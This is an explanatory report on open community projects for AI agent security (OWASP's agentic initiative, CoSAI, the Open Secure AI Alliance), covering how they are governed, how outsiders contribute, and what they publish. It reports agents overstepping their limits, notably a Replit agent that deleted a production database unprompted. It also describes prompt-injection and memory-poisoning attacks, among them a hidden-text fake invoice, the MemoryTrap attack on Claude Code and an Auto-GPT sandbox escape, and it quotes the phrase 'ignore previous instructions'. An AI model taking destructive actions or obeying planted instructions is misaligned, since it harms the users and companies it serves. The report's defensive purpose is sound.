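# Open Community Initiatives for AI Agent Security: How They Are Run and What They Have Produced

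## What are these initiatives, and what does "open" mean for them?

Since 2024, companies, foundations and volunteers have set up projects to secure AI agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through software tools, with little human input between steps. The projects publish draft guidance, standards and code, and ask people outside the founding organisations to improve them. They include the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security; the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which technology companies sponsor; and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker NVIDIA launched in July 2026. All of them use the word "open", but it covers several arrangements, and someone who can read a project's drafts for free may have no say in what the project adopts.

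### Why an agent is harder to secure than a chatbot

A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent also acts on what it produces. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six government agencies including CISA (2026) of the United States, lists an agent's parts as a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. In separate advice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains that people set an agent's goals, limits and permissions, and the agent then carries out actions over time, whereas a chat system only gives advice.

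An agent that reads a company's email and pays its suppliers holds separate credentials for the mailbox and the bank, and calls separate tools to fetch messages and send money. It keeps notes between sessions, such as each supplier's account number. Because anyone can email the company, the agent's input includes text written by strangers.

Now an attacker sends the agent a message that looks like an invoice. It contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to record new bank details for a real supplier and pay the outstanding balance today. If the agent complies, the payment goes out before anyone in accounts has opened the email. The false account number also stays in the agent's notes, so next month's payment goes to the attacker too. A chatbot given the same message might have written a misleading summary, but it could not have sent any money without a bank login.

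In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in an agent's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. SQL injection is a similar, older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by marking part of a request as data so that the database engine never runs that part.

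In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models allow no such cure. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the user's instructions from a stranger's email. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to instructions or by labeling outside text as data, but neither method creates a firm boundary. Filters for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

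He advises assuming that attackers will sometimes succeed in misleading the model, and limiting the damage it can then do. He passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party supplied the text it is processing. A stranger can't order payments from the company's account, so an agent that is reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule is sound, but it would stop the agent from paying invoices that arrive by email, which is the job the company wanted it for. If the company won't give that up, it has to settle for a weaker safeguard, such as having a person approve every new payee.

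That kind of check belongs in the harness, the software around the model that gives it context, passes its requests to tools and records what it does. The model in the example has no direct access to the bank. It writes a request to pay, and the harness either forwards the request or blocks it. If the fake invoice comes with a program attached and the agent runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, the sandbox can keep that program away from the company's other machines. The sandbox would not stop the payment, because the agent has permission to pay suppliers.

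So the model is only one of the places where security can fail. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists seven layers, the first of which is the model and the software that runs it. The other six are the agent's context and memory, the harness, the rules and identities, enforcement at the affected system, containment and recovery, and trusted hardware. In the invoice example, four companies might supply the model, the harness, the mail service and the payment system, and none of them could secure the agent alone. This gives even competitors a practical reason to work together. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that when the Alliance launched, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source projects, described its role as giving competitors a neutral place to collaborate.

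### How an outsider's change gets into a project

Suppose a security engineer at a small firm has seen the invoice attack. She wants a published guide on payment agents to recommend that companies confirm any change of bank details by phone.

The guide belongs to a project, which usually has a host foundation, a non-profit that holds the project's name, money and legal agreements. The Linux Foundation, OASIS Open and OWASP are all host foundations. Founders give up some control when they accept a host. OASIS Open, for instance, requires them to transfer any existing trademark they want to use in the project's name.

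Within the project, a working group, which CoSAI calls a workstream, drafts material on one topic. Some groups hold meetings where anyone can listen and speak, as OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* does every week. A group can also publish a request for comments (RFC), a draft that others can criticise and change before anyone adopts it. Members of the Alliance published one on 4 August 2026 for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting and studying AI incidents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited readers to discuss it, open issues and submit pull requests.

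An issue is a public note that something is wrong or missing. A pull request proposes an exact change to the text or code in a public repository, and a maintainer accepts or rejects it. To open one, the engineer copies the guide, adds her sentence about the phone call, and asks the project to accept the edited version.

Under the rules in OASIS Open's *Open Projects*, a pull request triggers an automatic check for a contributor licence agreement, which gives the host and later users permission to use the contributor's work. A contributor who hasn't agreed to one for that project is shown a click-through version. If an employer owns the work, the employer should sign an agreement too. OASIS Open adds a patent clause to these agreements so that a contributor's patents don't later hinder a standard.

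Then the maintainer decides. Many projects also have a steering committee, which decides the project's technical direction and approves its results. CoSAI formed one in October 2024. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024), the committee oversees releases, manages the workstreams, and advises a separate governing board.

Finally, the licence sets out what readers may do with the published guide. OASIS Open supports seven common licences, including Apache 2.0, MIT and CC-BY 4.0, and all seven permit copying and adaptation. So if the maintainer turns the engineer down, the engineer can publish her own version, but not as the project's official guide. The official name is a large part of why anyone would read the guide.

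### Five rights

The engineer's case involves five separate rights, and "open" may cover any number of them:

- reading the results
- commenting on drafts
- submitting changes
- approving changes
- governing the project, which includes setting its agenda and choosing who approves changes

OASIS Open's general rules show how a project can grant some kinds of access and withhold others. Anyone can view a project's files without logging in. Anyone with an account on GitHub, which hosts the projects' repositories, can comment, report errors and request features. Anyone who signs the contributor agreement can submit a pull request. The engineer can get all of this access within an afternoon.

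However, only maintainers respond to pull requests, and the project's governing board appoints them. The board also votes on releases and decides whether to put work forward as a formal standard. It consists of one representative from each sponsoring organisation, and sponsors pay annual dues based on their number of employees. The engineer might become a maintainer on merit, since OASIS Open names commitment and expertise as the main criteria, but to join the board she would need an employer that sponsors the project.

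A project with these rules can truthfully call itself open. It is also a project in which the sponsors have the last word.

The gap may be narrower in practice than the rules suggest. OASIS Open urges boards to seek consensus and to consult the community even on decisions that belong to the board. Participants can attend board meetings, and the board must post the outcomes of each one. Before work can become an OASIS Standard, at least three users who have implemented it must submit statements, and it must then go through a 60-day public review. An outsider with a good argument and some patience may well get her way, but unlike a sponsor with a vote, she depends on the board's willingness to listen.

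A security project has good reason to restrict who can approve changes. If anyone could, the attacker with the fake invoice could delete the advice about phoning the supplier. That reason is much weaker for governance, where the usual justification for restrictions is money. The Coalition for Secure AI says on its GitHub page that it relies on sponsors' financial commitments because technical participation is free to all developers. The Open Source Security Foundation, which works on the security of open source software generally, has a similar division. Under its *Organizational Structure Overview*, technical council meetings are generally public, while the board, which oversees the budget and legal structure, may meet in private.

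"Open" has another meaning that is easily confused with these. In "open source" and "open-weight model", it means that anyone can download the product, run it and modify their own copy. NVIDIA used this meaning at the Alliance's launch, calling in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* for models, harnesses and tools "that any defender can study, adapt and deploy". A company can release software on those terms without accepting code from anyone else. An open community project must publish its drafts or code and also accept proposed changes from people outside its founding organisations.

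### The main initiatives

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) came first. Its founders announced it at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024), and CoSAI lists six premier sponsors and eight others from that time. Five months later, OWASP announced its own initiative and planned to produce a threat model and a guide to securing agents first. A year after that, OWASP (2025) released a list of the ten main risks in agent applications.

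The later initiatives are concentrated at the Linux Foundation. Its Agentic AI Foundation oversees software that many agents depend on, though security isn't its main purpose. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* lists the three founding contributions, of which the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, matters most for security. TRACE is narrower, and *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a standard for verifiable evidence from agents while they run. NVIDIA handed the Alliance over to the Linux Foundation about five weeks after its launch, according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* (2026).

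| Date | Initiative | Host | Founders | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2024 | Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | OASIS Open | Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and eight other sponsors | Guidance papers, risk framework, code |
| December 2024 | Agentic Security Initiative | OWASP | OWASP's LLM and Gen AI Security Project | Threat taxonomy, top-ten list, practical guides |
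| December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation | Linux Foundation | Anthropic, Block and OpenAI contributed the first projects | Protocols and agent software |
| 27 July 2026 | Open Secure AI Alliance | Linux Foundation (since September 2026) | NVIDIA and partner companies | Security tools, RFCs |
| 4 August 2026 | SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance | Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others | Draft proposal for an incident exchange |
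| August 2026 | TRACE | Linux Foundation | AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and TII | Technical standard |

Invitation-only programmes are outside the scope of this report, even when they are useful, because the public cannot take part in them. The clearest example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes the project as restricted, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* notes that only a select few could use the model. People without an invitation have no draft to comment on and nowhere to send a pull request, though they may still benefit if participants find and fix flaws in software that everyone uses.

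Glasswing also has a different purpose. It uses a powerful model to find vulnerabilities in existing software, whereas agent security protects the agents themselves and the people who rely on them. Many efforts that are more open share Glasswing's purpose. Poireault describes five coalitions that formed in mid-2026 to cope with a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports about open source software: Lightwell, Athena, Akrites, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance. Of these, only the Open Secure AI Alliance has also made agent security a central aim.

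## How does OWASP turn volunteers' work into guidance on agent security?

OWASP publishes free guidance and tools for software security. Its members elect seven directors to its Global Board for two-year terms, and the board meets in public (OWASP, *Global Board*). Developers know OWASP best for its top-ten lists of security risks. In 2023 a group of volunteers wrote one for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The group then took on more work and became the GenAI Security Project. In March 2025 OWASP made it a Flagship project, a status it gives to few projects and only after a vote of the Global Board (OWASP, 2025).

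The Agentic Security Initiative is part of that project. The LLM list already had an entry on excessive agency, the danger of giving a model more power to act than its task needs, but the volunteers thought agents needed fuller treatment. When OWASP announced the initiative in December 2024, it pointed to agents' long-term memory, their use of tools, and the difficulty people have supervising many agents at once. The initiative aimed to publish its first documents by February 2025 and released a taxonomy of threats to agents that month.

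### Who does the work, and who has a vote

The project's charter opens participation to researchers, companies, policymakers and practising engineers, and commits OWASP to making all the results free. Contributors don't have to be OWASP members. Under OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor*, they also don't sign a contributor agreement, although they would at OASIS Open. Anyone who adds text or code to a project document automatically gives the project permission to publish it under an open licence.

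The engineer who wants companies to confirm new bank details by phone would start by requesting access to OWASP's Slack workspace, where the volunteers talk. She could attend the initiative's open weekly meeting or just read the Slack discussions for a while. Each document typically goes through four sprints, which are short rounds of drafting and review, and she could join any of them. If her contribution is significant, the published document will list her name.

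The project makes most decisions without a vote, through what OWASP's *Project Governance* calls lazy consensus. A proposal passes if nobody objects during a waiting period of at least 72 hours. Disagreements that people can't settle themselves go to the lead of that initiative, then to the core team that manages the whole project, and finally to the project's own board of directors.

Questions of strategy or legal standing require a vote. Anyone may join the discussion, but only initiative leads, core team members and directors cast binding votes. The engineer could gain a binding vote by proposing her own initiative. She would write a page or two on its goals, deliverables and contributors, and include a version of the plan that costs nothing. The core team tries to review the proposal within four weeks, then it and the board vote. If a simple majority approves, she becomes the initiative's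 lead and joins the core team.

The current board and core team elect directors to two-year terms. Ordinary contributors have no vote, and the board can rewrite the governance rules on its own at any time. Nobody can buy a seat, though. To join the board, the engineer would need a lot of spare time, but she wouldn't need an employer that sponsors the project, as she would to join an OASIS Open project's board.

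### What sponsors receive

The project began taking sponsors in November 2024. The first sponsors listed by OWASP (2024) were mostly companies that sell security products, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera and HiddenLayer. OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* sets the annual price of Gold sponsorship at $35,000 for a company with more than 1,000 employees and $25,000 for a smaller one. Silver sponsorship costs $15,000 and $10,000 respectively, and young companies with little venture funding pay $2,500 less at either level.

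For that money, OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* offers publicity through a logo on the website and in each document the project produces, a dedicated page and joint webinars, as well as discounts on events. OWASP says there that sponsorship has no effect on governance, and the voting rules support this by giving sponsors no votes.

Companies can also take part by letting their employees volunteer. In comments from new sponsors that OWASP (2026) published in March, the head of NeuralTrust described his company as both a sponsor of the agent list and a contributor to it, and Straiker's chief architect described himself as an active contributor. These people know the subject well, and it would be foolish to turn them away, but their employers benefit when customers worry about the risks the firms' products address. The project also publishes a regular guide to the products on the market.

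OWASP itself sometimes fails to distinguish clearly between security and sales. In the same announcement, it cited larger companies' purchases of five former sponsors as a sign of how far its frameworks had shaped the market. The purchases show that buyers wanted AI security products, but they are weak evidence that OWASP's documents contributed much to that demand.

### From first draft to published list

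The initiative's best-known product is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The volunteers started from their own taxonomy, which has 17 types of threat, according to Fidelis Security. That is a lot for a developer to take in, and OWASP planned to refine the taxonomy and distil it into a prioritised list of ten, according to its *Agentic Security Top 10 Global Kickoff Presentation*.

Public work began during the 2025 Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Volunteers there and in London, Athens and Tel Aviv joined a one-hour video call, for which 184 people had registered on OWASP's event page. The organisers presented a first public draft, opened it for consultation, and brought in guests from Microsoft, Oracle, the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

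Beck moved the text of one of the Top 10's entries from a Google Doc to GitHub so that others could review it, in a pull request titled *Update ASI06_Memory_and_Context_Poisoning .md*. Keren Katz, who co-led the Top 10, left about ten comments and asked for a comparison with OWASP's existing frameworks. Beck made changes, then asked to merge the text and leave the comparison for later. A reader named Mohsin suggested that developers watch for slow changes in an agent's behaviour and clear its memory at regular intervals. A further suggestion was to cover "cognitive drift", in which an agent's memory departs from the facts without any attacker, for instance because of mistakes in its summaries of old conversations.

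Judging by a summary in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, the final entry includes something close to both suggestions. It covers gradual drift, though caused by repeated small attacks, and recommends letting unverified memories expire. The volunteers may already have had these ideas, but the exchange shows that an outsider's comment reached the people who wrote the text, and that anyone could see what became of it.

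An expert review board also checked the draft. Its members included Apostol Vassilev of NIST, two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team (which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses), and specialists from Cisco, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Under the project's rules, such a board advises and helps validate the work but has no binding vote. OWASP (2025) said in its press release that the European Commission was also represented. Its launch post lists no board member from the Commission, though it lists Alejandro Saucedo as an EU adviser.

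OWASP (2025) published the list on 9 December 2025 and credited more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. It was still the current edition a year later.

### The ten risks

The names below are the final ones, though some changed late. The sixth entry was "Memory & Context Injection" in the release candidate, and OWASP still called the first one "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its press release the day after publication. The examples come from the launch post and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by the list's other co-lead.

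| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the user's goal with an attacker's | EchoLeak: an email made Microsoft's Copilot leak data without a click |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses tools it has permission to use, but harmfully | Destructive output from Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent acquires credentials meant for someone else | Hypothetical: a coding agent's powerful GitHub token leaks to a lesser agent |
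| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An agent loads a malicious or altered tool, prompt or other component while running | An exploit of GitHub's Model Context Protocol tool |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | An agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page got Auto-GPT to run a script that escaped its sandbox |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in an agent's memory affects later work | An attack on the long-term memory of Google's Gemini |
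| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged, altered or repeated messages | Hypothetical: a fake agent copies a real one's description |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Hypothetical: a false alarm leads security agents to shut down a network |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because an agent sounds sure | Hypothetical: a finance worker approves a "verified" payment |
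| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | An agent at Replit deleted a production database |

The entries overlap a good deal. The fake invoice described earlier hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01), makes it misuse the payment tool (ASI02) and leaves a false account number in its notes (ASI06). If a manager approves the payment because the agent called it routine, the attack also falls under ASI09. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes similar chains and reports the principle OWASP offers against them, "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for a safe, limited task.

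### Did data decide the order?

OWASP called the guidance "data-driven" in its press release. Sotiropoulos described the aim as combining real incidents and exploits with expert views. Neither the press release nor the launch post gives a scoring formula, a vote count or a set of incidents that would let someone else reproduce the ranking. The ranking is best understood as expert judgement, informed by incidents and revised after public comment.

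The evidence for the ten entries is also uneven. In the launch post, OWASP named a case for six of them but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, for which Sotiropoulos used invented scenarios. Not all six cases were criminal attacks. The Auto-GPT case was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security, and the Replit case involved no attacker, because the company's agent did the damage unprompted.

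Agents that work together were still new in 2025, so there were few incidents to count, and a list restricted to well-documented attacks would have left out dangers that engineers could foresee. But ASI03's higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that it has caused more harm than ASI07, or will. Several contributors work for companies with products to sell, and a published method would have let outsiders check whether commercial interests had affected the order.

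OWASP (2026) has since drawn on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its other list, the LLM Top 10. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the agent security company Zenity and a member of the expert review board, called it the first edition to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. He said the ranking and the data matched most clearly on excessive agency, which is now in third place. OWASP has yet to make the same comparison for the agent list.

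### One entry in full: memory and context poisoning

ASI06 covers attacks in which someone plants false or malicious content in an agent's context or memory to influence its later behaviour. Context is the text available to the model during a task. Memory is what the system keeps for later, such as summaries of past conversations, stored results, and documents it can search.

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into an agent's input, and the agent saves it. The agent later retrieves the text, perhaps after weeks, while doing something else. By then, nothing distinguishes it from the agent's own knowledge. An ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, may do its damage once and be gone when the session ends. In the Gemini example, Sotiropoulos describes false facts and instructions that kept affecting the system's answers for weeks. Agents that share a memory can also spread the false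 information to one another.

A more detailed case came to light after the list was published. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) was written by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, who was on a Cisco team that found a vulnerability in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named it MemoryTrap. The attack began when a developer copied a repository that an attacker had prepared. Claude Code detected that some required software packages were missing and offered to install them, as a developer would want. Once the developer agreed, the malicious content spread beyond the project into the agent's saved memory and its hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically at set points. From memory it reached the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as especially trustworthy.

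The content then affected other projects and survived a restart of the computer. After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic stopped putting users' memories in the system prompt. The author considers this the right fix for that one route, and asks how many other tools still treat all their stored content as trustworthy.

OWASP advises developers to check content before it enters memory, and to keep each user's or customer's memory separate so that one poisoned entry can't reach everyone. The system should also record where each memory came from and how far to trust it, let unverified entries expire, and ask a person before relying on a memory for something risky. Beck's draft also suggested showing an agent only the memories relevant to its current task.

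Of these measures, a record of where data came from would be especially useful to the company with the fake invoice. If the record shows that the account number came from an unverified email, the system can block its use until somebody has phoned the supplier. Checking the content might not help, since a false account number looks just like a real one. Separate memories for separate customers would do nothing, because the attack stays within one company's accounts department.

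The same difficulty applies to Agent Memory Guard, an open source program that Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes as OWASP's reference implementation for ASI06. It sits between an agent and its memory and inspects everything the agent saves or retrieves. It looks for typical signs of prompt injection and compares protected entries with a stored fingerprint to detect changes made by another route. A plain note with new bank details, saved by the agent itself, might well pass both checks unless the company had written a rule about bank details.

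### Practice, incident reports and research

The initiative has kept publishing since the list came out. Its most hands-on product is FinBot, a fictional financial services application with an AI agent that people can safely attack. It is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players score by breaking in. The volunteers recruited developers for it through an open call on OWASP's event page and used it for a free hackathon in San Francisco in March 2026. Developers who have manipulated FinBot's agent themselves probably remember the lesson better than those who have only read about goal hijacking.

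The GenAI Security Project also publishes round-ups of recent exploits. OWASP features the one for the first quarter of 2026, which covers 1 January to 11 April, on the initiative's page. Regular round-ups could give the next edition of the agent list the evidence that the first edition lacked.

The second edition of the initiative's governance report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, followed in June 2026. It covers how organisations adopt agents and which regulations apply to them. According to CyberMaterial's summary of an Infosecurity Magazine article, the report also matches the controls in the Top 10 to different levels of risk, so a simple office assistant doesn't need the same protection as an agent that helps run a factory.

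OWASP planned to announce another body, the Agentic Research Council, on 4 June at the Infosecurity Europe conference. The council is supposed to bring researchers, companies and governments together to turn findings into defences sooner, because academic research can take years while agents change within months. It plans to keep a public list of research topics, hold regular working groups and sponsor doctoral work. Its first subject is how large numbers of agents interact, since a group may have weaknesses that nobody would find by testing each agent alone. Sotiropoulos argued that such groups work too fast for people to approve every step. He wants software to enforce policy on each agent while people supervise from a distance.

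### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS), which joined the OWASP project in September 2026, is meant to provide that kind of enforcement. It is a specification, a set of technical rules that different companies can follow so that their products work together. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* presents the standard as a way to write a safety policy once and apply it to agents built with different software.

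The standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent must wait for permission. BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* lists receiving input, calling a tool, running code and storing a memory as examples. At each hook, a separate program called a Guardian Agent receives a description of what the agent is about to do and compares it with the organisation's rules. The Guardian can then permit, deny or modify the action, according to the Agent Control Standard repository.

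Suppose the accounts agent tries to save the false bank details. This triggers the hook for storing a memory. The Guardian finds a rule that bank details may change only after a phone call, so it denies the request. If the details were saved anyway, the Guardian could still stop the payment when the agent triggered the hook for calling a tool.

Companies can also use ACS to log each step an agent takes, in formats that security teams' software can already read. They can also keep an inventory, the Agent Bill of Materials, which lists the models, tools, data sources and memory stores the agent is using and is updated when they change. If a tool turns out to be malicious, the company can look up which of its agents depend on it.

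Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes the standard's first version, 0.1.0, which has a small mandatory core. The logs and the inventory are optional layers, so two products can both follow the standard and offer quite different protection. The standard's name may also cause confusion, because Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* is a separate project with a similar purpose and the same initials.

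The Agent Control Standard (ACS) launched independently in May 2026, outside the process that OWASP's volunteers used to produce the Top 10. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* names Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury of Zenity among its coordinators. Both already had roles at OWASP, Bargury on the expert review board and Lambros on the initiative's core team. OWASP's *Core Team Member* discloses Lambros's job at Zenity, but the project's governance rules have no provision for conflicts of interest, and people who already help run a project can more easily donate a standard to it.

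### Can anyone test an agent against a top-ten list?

An auditor checking an agent's security needs more specific requirements than "protect the agent's memory". For example, a requirement could say that the agent must refuse to pay a changed account number until a named employee has confirmed it. The auditor can test this by sending the agent a fake invoice with a changed account number and seeing whether it pays.

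An unsigned online assessment, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, praises the older list for teaching developers about the risks, but finds no audit procedures in it, no criteria for evidence, and no way to derive a test plan directly. Much the same is true of the agent list. It recommends defences such as "validate content", but auditors must decide for themselves what counts as validation and how much is enough.

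OWASP concedes part of this in the repository for its LLM list, which describes the list as an awareness document that represents a broad consensus. That description is fair. Sotiropoulos defends the agent work by saying that companies need advice they can use now, before formal standards bodies have finished theirs. Agents were already deleting databases in 2025, which supports his case for publishing quickly, but a list published quickly can still be too vague to test.

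OWASP's *Agentic AI Security Initiative* has also built material around its Top 10 list of risks. FinBot lets people practise attacks. A crosswalk matches the ten risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a separate standard for certifying AI agents, so the initiative can direct a company to something more exact than the list. When it launched the Top 10, OWASP also announced an "adoption challenge" with certification for organisations that put the list into practice.

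ACS comes closest to a testable standard, because a tester can check whether an agent stops to ask the Guardian before sending money. The company still has to write the Guardian's rules. If those rules don't require a phone call when a supplier's bank details change, the agent can follow the standard and still pay an attacker.

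## How does the Coalition for Secure AI combine company sponsors with public repositories?

Every company that pays annual dues to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) can appoint a voting member of its governing board, which approves official releases. OWASP's sponsors, by contrast, get publicity but no votes. Anyone can join CoSAI's drafting meetings and propose changes to the work on GitHub.

### Founders and sponsors

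CoSAI grew partly out of Google's Secure AI Framework, published in 2023. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote that no industry framework works in practice without close collaboration and a forum for it.

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) said that developers had to use a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. It set out to cover the security of building, deploying and running AI systems, including protection against model theft, training data poisoning and prompt injection. It excluded misinformation, bias, hateful content and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages.

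The frontier labs have been in CoSAI from the start, though they are absent from the Open Secure AI Alliance. CoSAI's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI* (2024) lists Google among the premier sponsors, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Cohere among the other founders. Meta joined as a premier sponsor in February 2026.

The rest of the premier sponsor list has changed a good deal. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) includes Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI among the premier sponsors but no longer lists Intel. By the following February, Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI were also off the list, and the premier sponsors were EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler.

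### What the dues buy

CoSAI is an OASIS Open Project, so OASIS hosts it and it develops code, specifications or other documents under open source licences. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) require at least one sponsor, enough money in dues, and one named contributor to start such a project. The founders also write a binding scope, which the board can later clarify or narrow but not widen. Narrowing it requires a special majority, which OASIS Open's *Special Majority* defines as at least two thirds of voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against.

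Premier sponsorship costs $70,000 a year, according to CoSAI's *Join Us*. General sponsorship ranges from $2,600 for companies with fewer than ten employees to $31,500 for those with 2,000 or more. Universities and non-profit trade associations pay $1,300. Each sponsor has one board vote regardless of what it pays, so a nine-person company paying $2,600 has the same vote as Google. The engineer who wants companies to confirm new bank details by phone works for a small firm, which would pay $6,300 for a board seat if it has 40 employees.

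In its governance rules, CoSAI (2024) gives a seat on the technical steering committee to each premier or founding sponsor that wants one. Other sponsors, which pay less, have no such right.

| Body | Who belongs to it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | One representative per sponsor, plus one from the steering committee | Creates workstreams, controls the budget, approves official releases, decides what to submit as a standard |
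| Technical steering committee | Representatives of premier and founding sponsors, plus a few people from outside the sponsors | Plans each workstream's work with the board, picks workstream leads, votes on finished work before the board decides whether to approve it |
| Workstream leads | Anyone the steering committee selects, with or without a sponsor | Set meeting agendas, keep the work on schedule, manage the repository |

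The rules allow one non-sponsor seat on the steering committee per workstream, with a minimum of two, and the board fills these seats. No company or other legal entity may hold more than one voting seat on the committee. Members who miss two meetings in a row without notice lose their vote until they have attended two more.

CoSAI makes everyday decisions by lazy consensus, as OWASP does, but it allows more time for objections, with at least seven working days for a major change. Lazy consensus isn't enough to finish a document or to propose a specification as a standard.

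### How an outsider's control gets into the Risk Map

To add her phone call to the CoSAI Risk Map, a public collection of AI risks and the controls that reduce them, the engineer would first subscribe to a workstream's public mailing list. According to CoSAI's *Onboarding information for new Workstream members*, the programme managers then invite her to the workstream's meetings, usually held every week or two. They also add her to a Google Drive folder of drafts, which she can read straight away but can write in only after signing a contributor licence agreement.

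The folder makes CoSAI a little less open than it appears from its GitHub pages. OASIS requires projects to keep their discussions and documents on publicly visible tools, but someone who watches only the repositories may miss a draft until it is nearly finished. Joining the list, which is free, avoids this.

The licence agreement could take longer, because if the engineer contributes on behalf of her firm, OASIS Open must decline her work until the firm has signed too. CoSAI wants these signatures so that it can later submit its work to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

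CoSAI's *Contributing* describes the next steps. The engineer opens an issue using a template for new controls, where she lists the risks her control addresses. She then opens a pull request against the "develop" branch, where changes wait for approval. Maintainers are supposed to respond within three working days. At this stage they check formatting and technical correctness, and if they find no problems, they merge her text into "develop".

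Every two weeks, the accumulated changes go to the CoSAI community for a second review. Members can debate whether a proposed control, such as a phone call, belongs in the Risk Map. If they agree that it does, the control moves to the main branch, which is the authoritative version. Separating the two reviews is sensible because a well-formatted file can still contain bad security advice.

A white paper or other official release requires more approval steps. The workstream leads first get agreement from the contributors. The steering committee and the board then have five days to review the text, after which a majority of all the steering committee's voting members must approve it. Finally, the board holds a call for consensus lasting three to five days. OASIS requires 14 days' notice to contributors before that call, so the last stage takes at least 17 days.

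CoSAI's paper on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common interface between agents and tools, went through this process. The board approved it on 8 January 2026, and the published copy includes a code that identifies the exact version in the repository. OASIS Open announced the paper on 27 January in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026).

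The review missed some errors. The approved text still has the heading "Status: Draft". It describes three ways to deploy MCP but labels the last one number four, and it refers to prompt injection as threat 12 when it is threat 11. Correcting these errors could be an easy first pull request for an outside contributor.

Contributors may use AI to help them write, but they must disclose it. They remain responsible for what they submit, and CoSAI requires a person to review or edit anything it publishes.

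### Four workstreams

CoSAI began with three workstreams. One, on software supply chains, works on ways to record who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since. Another helps defenders decide where to invest as attackers start using AI. The third, on risk governance, is developing a checklist and scorecard companies can use to judge whether an AI product is ready to launch.

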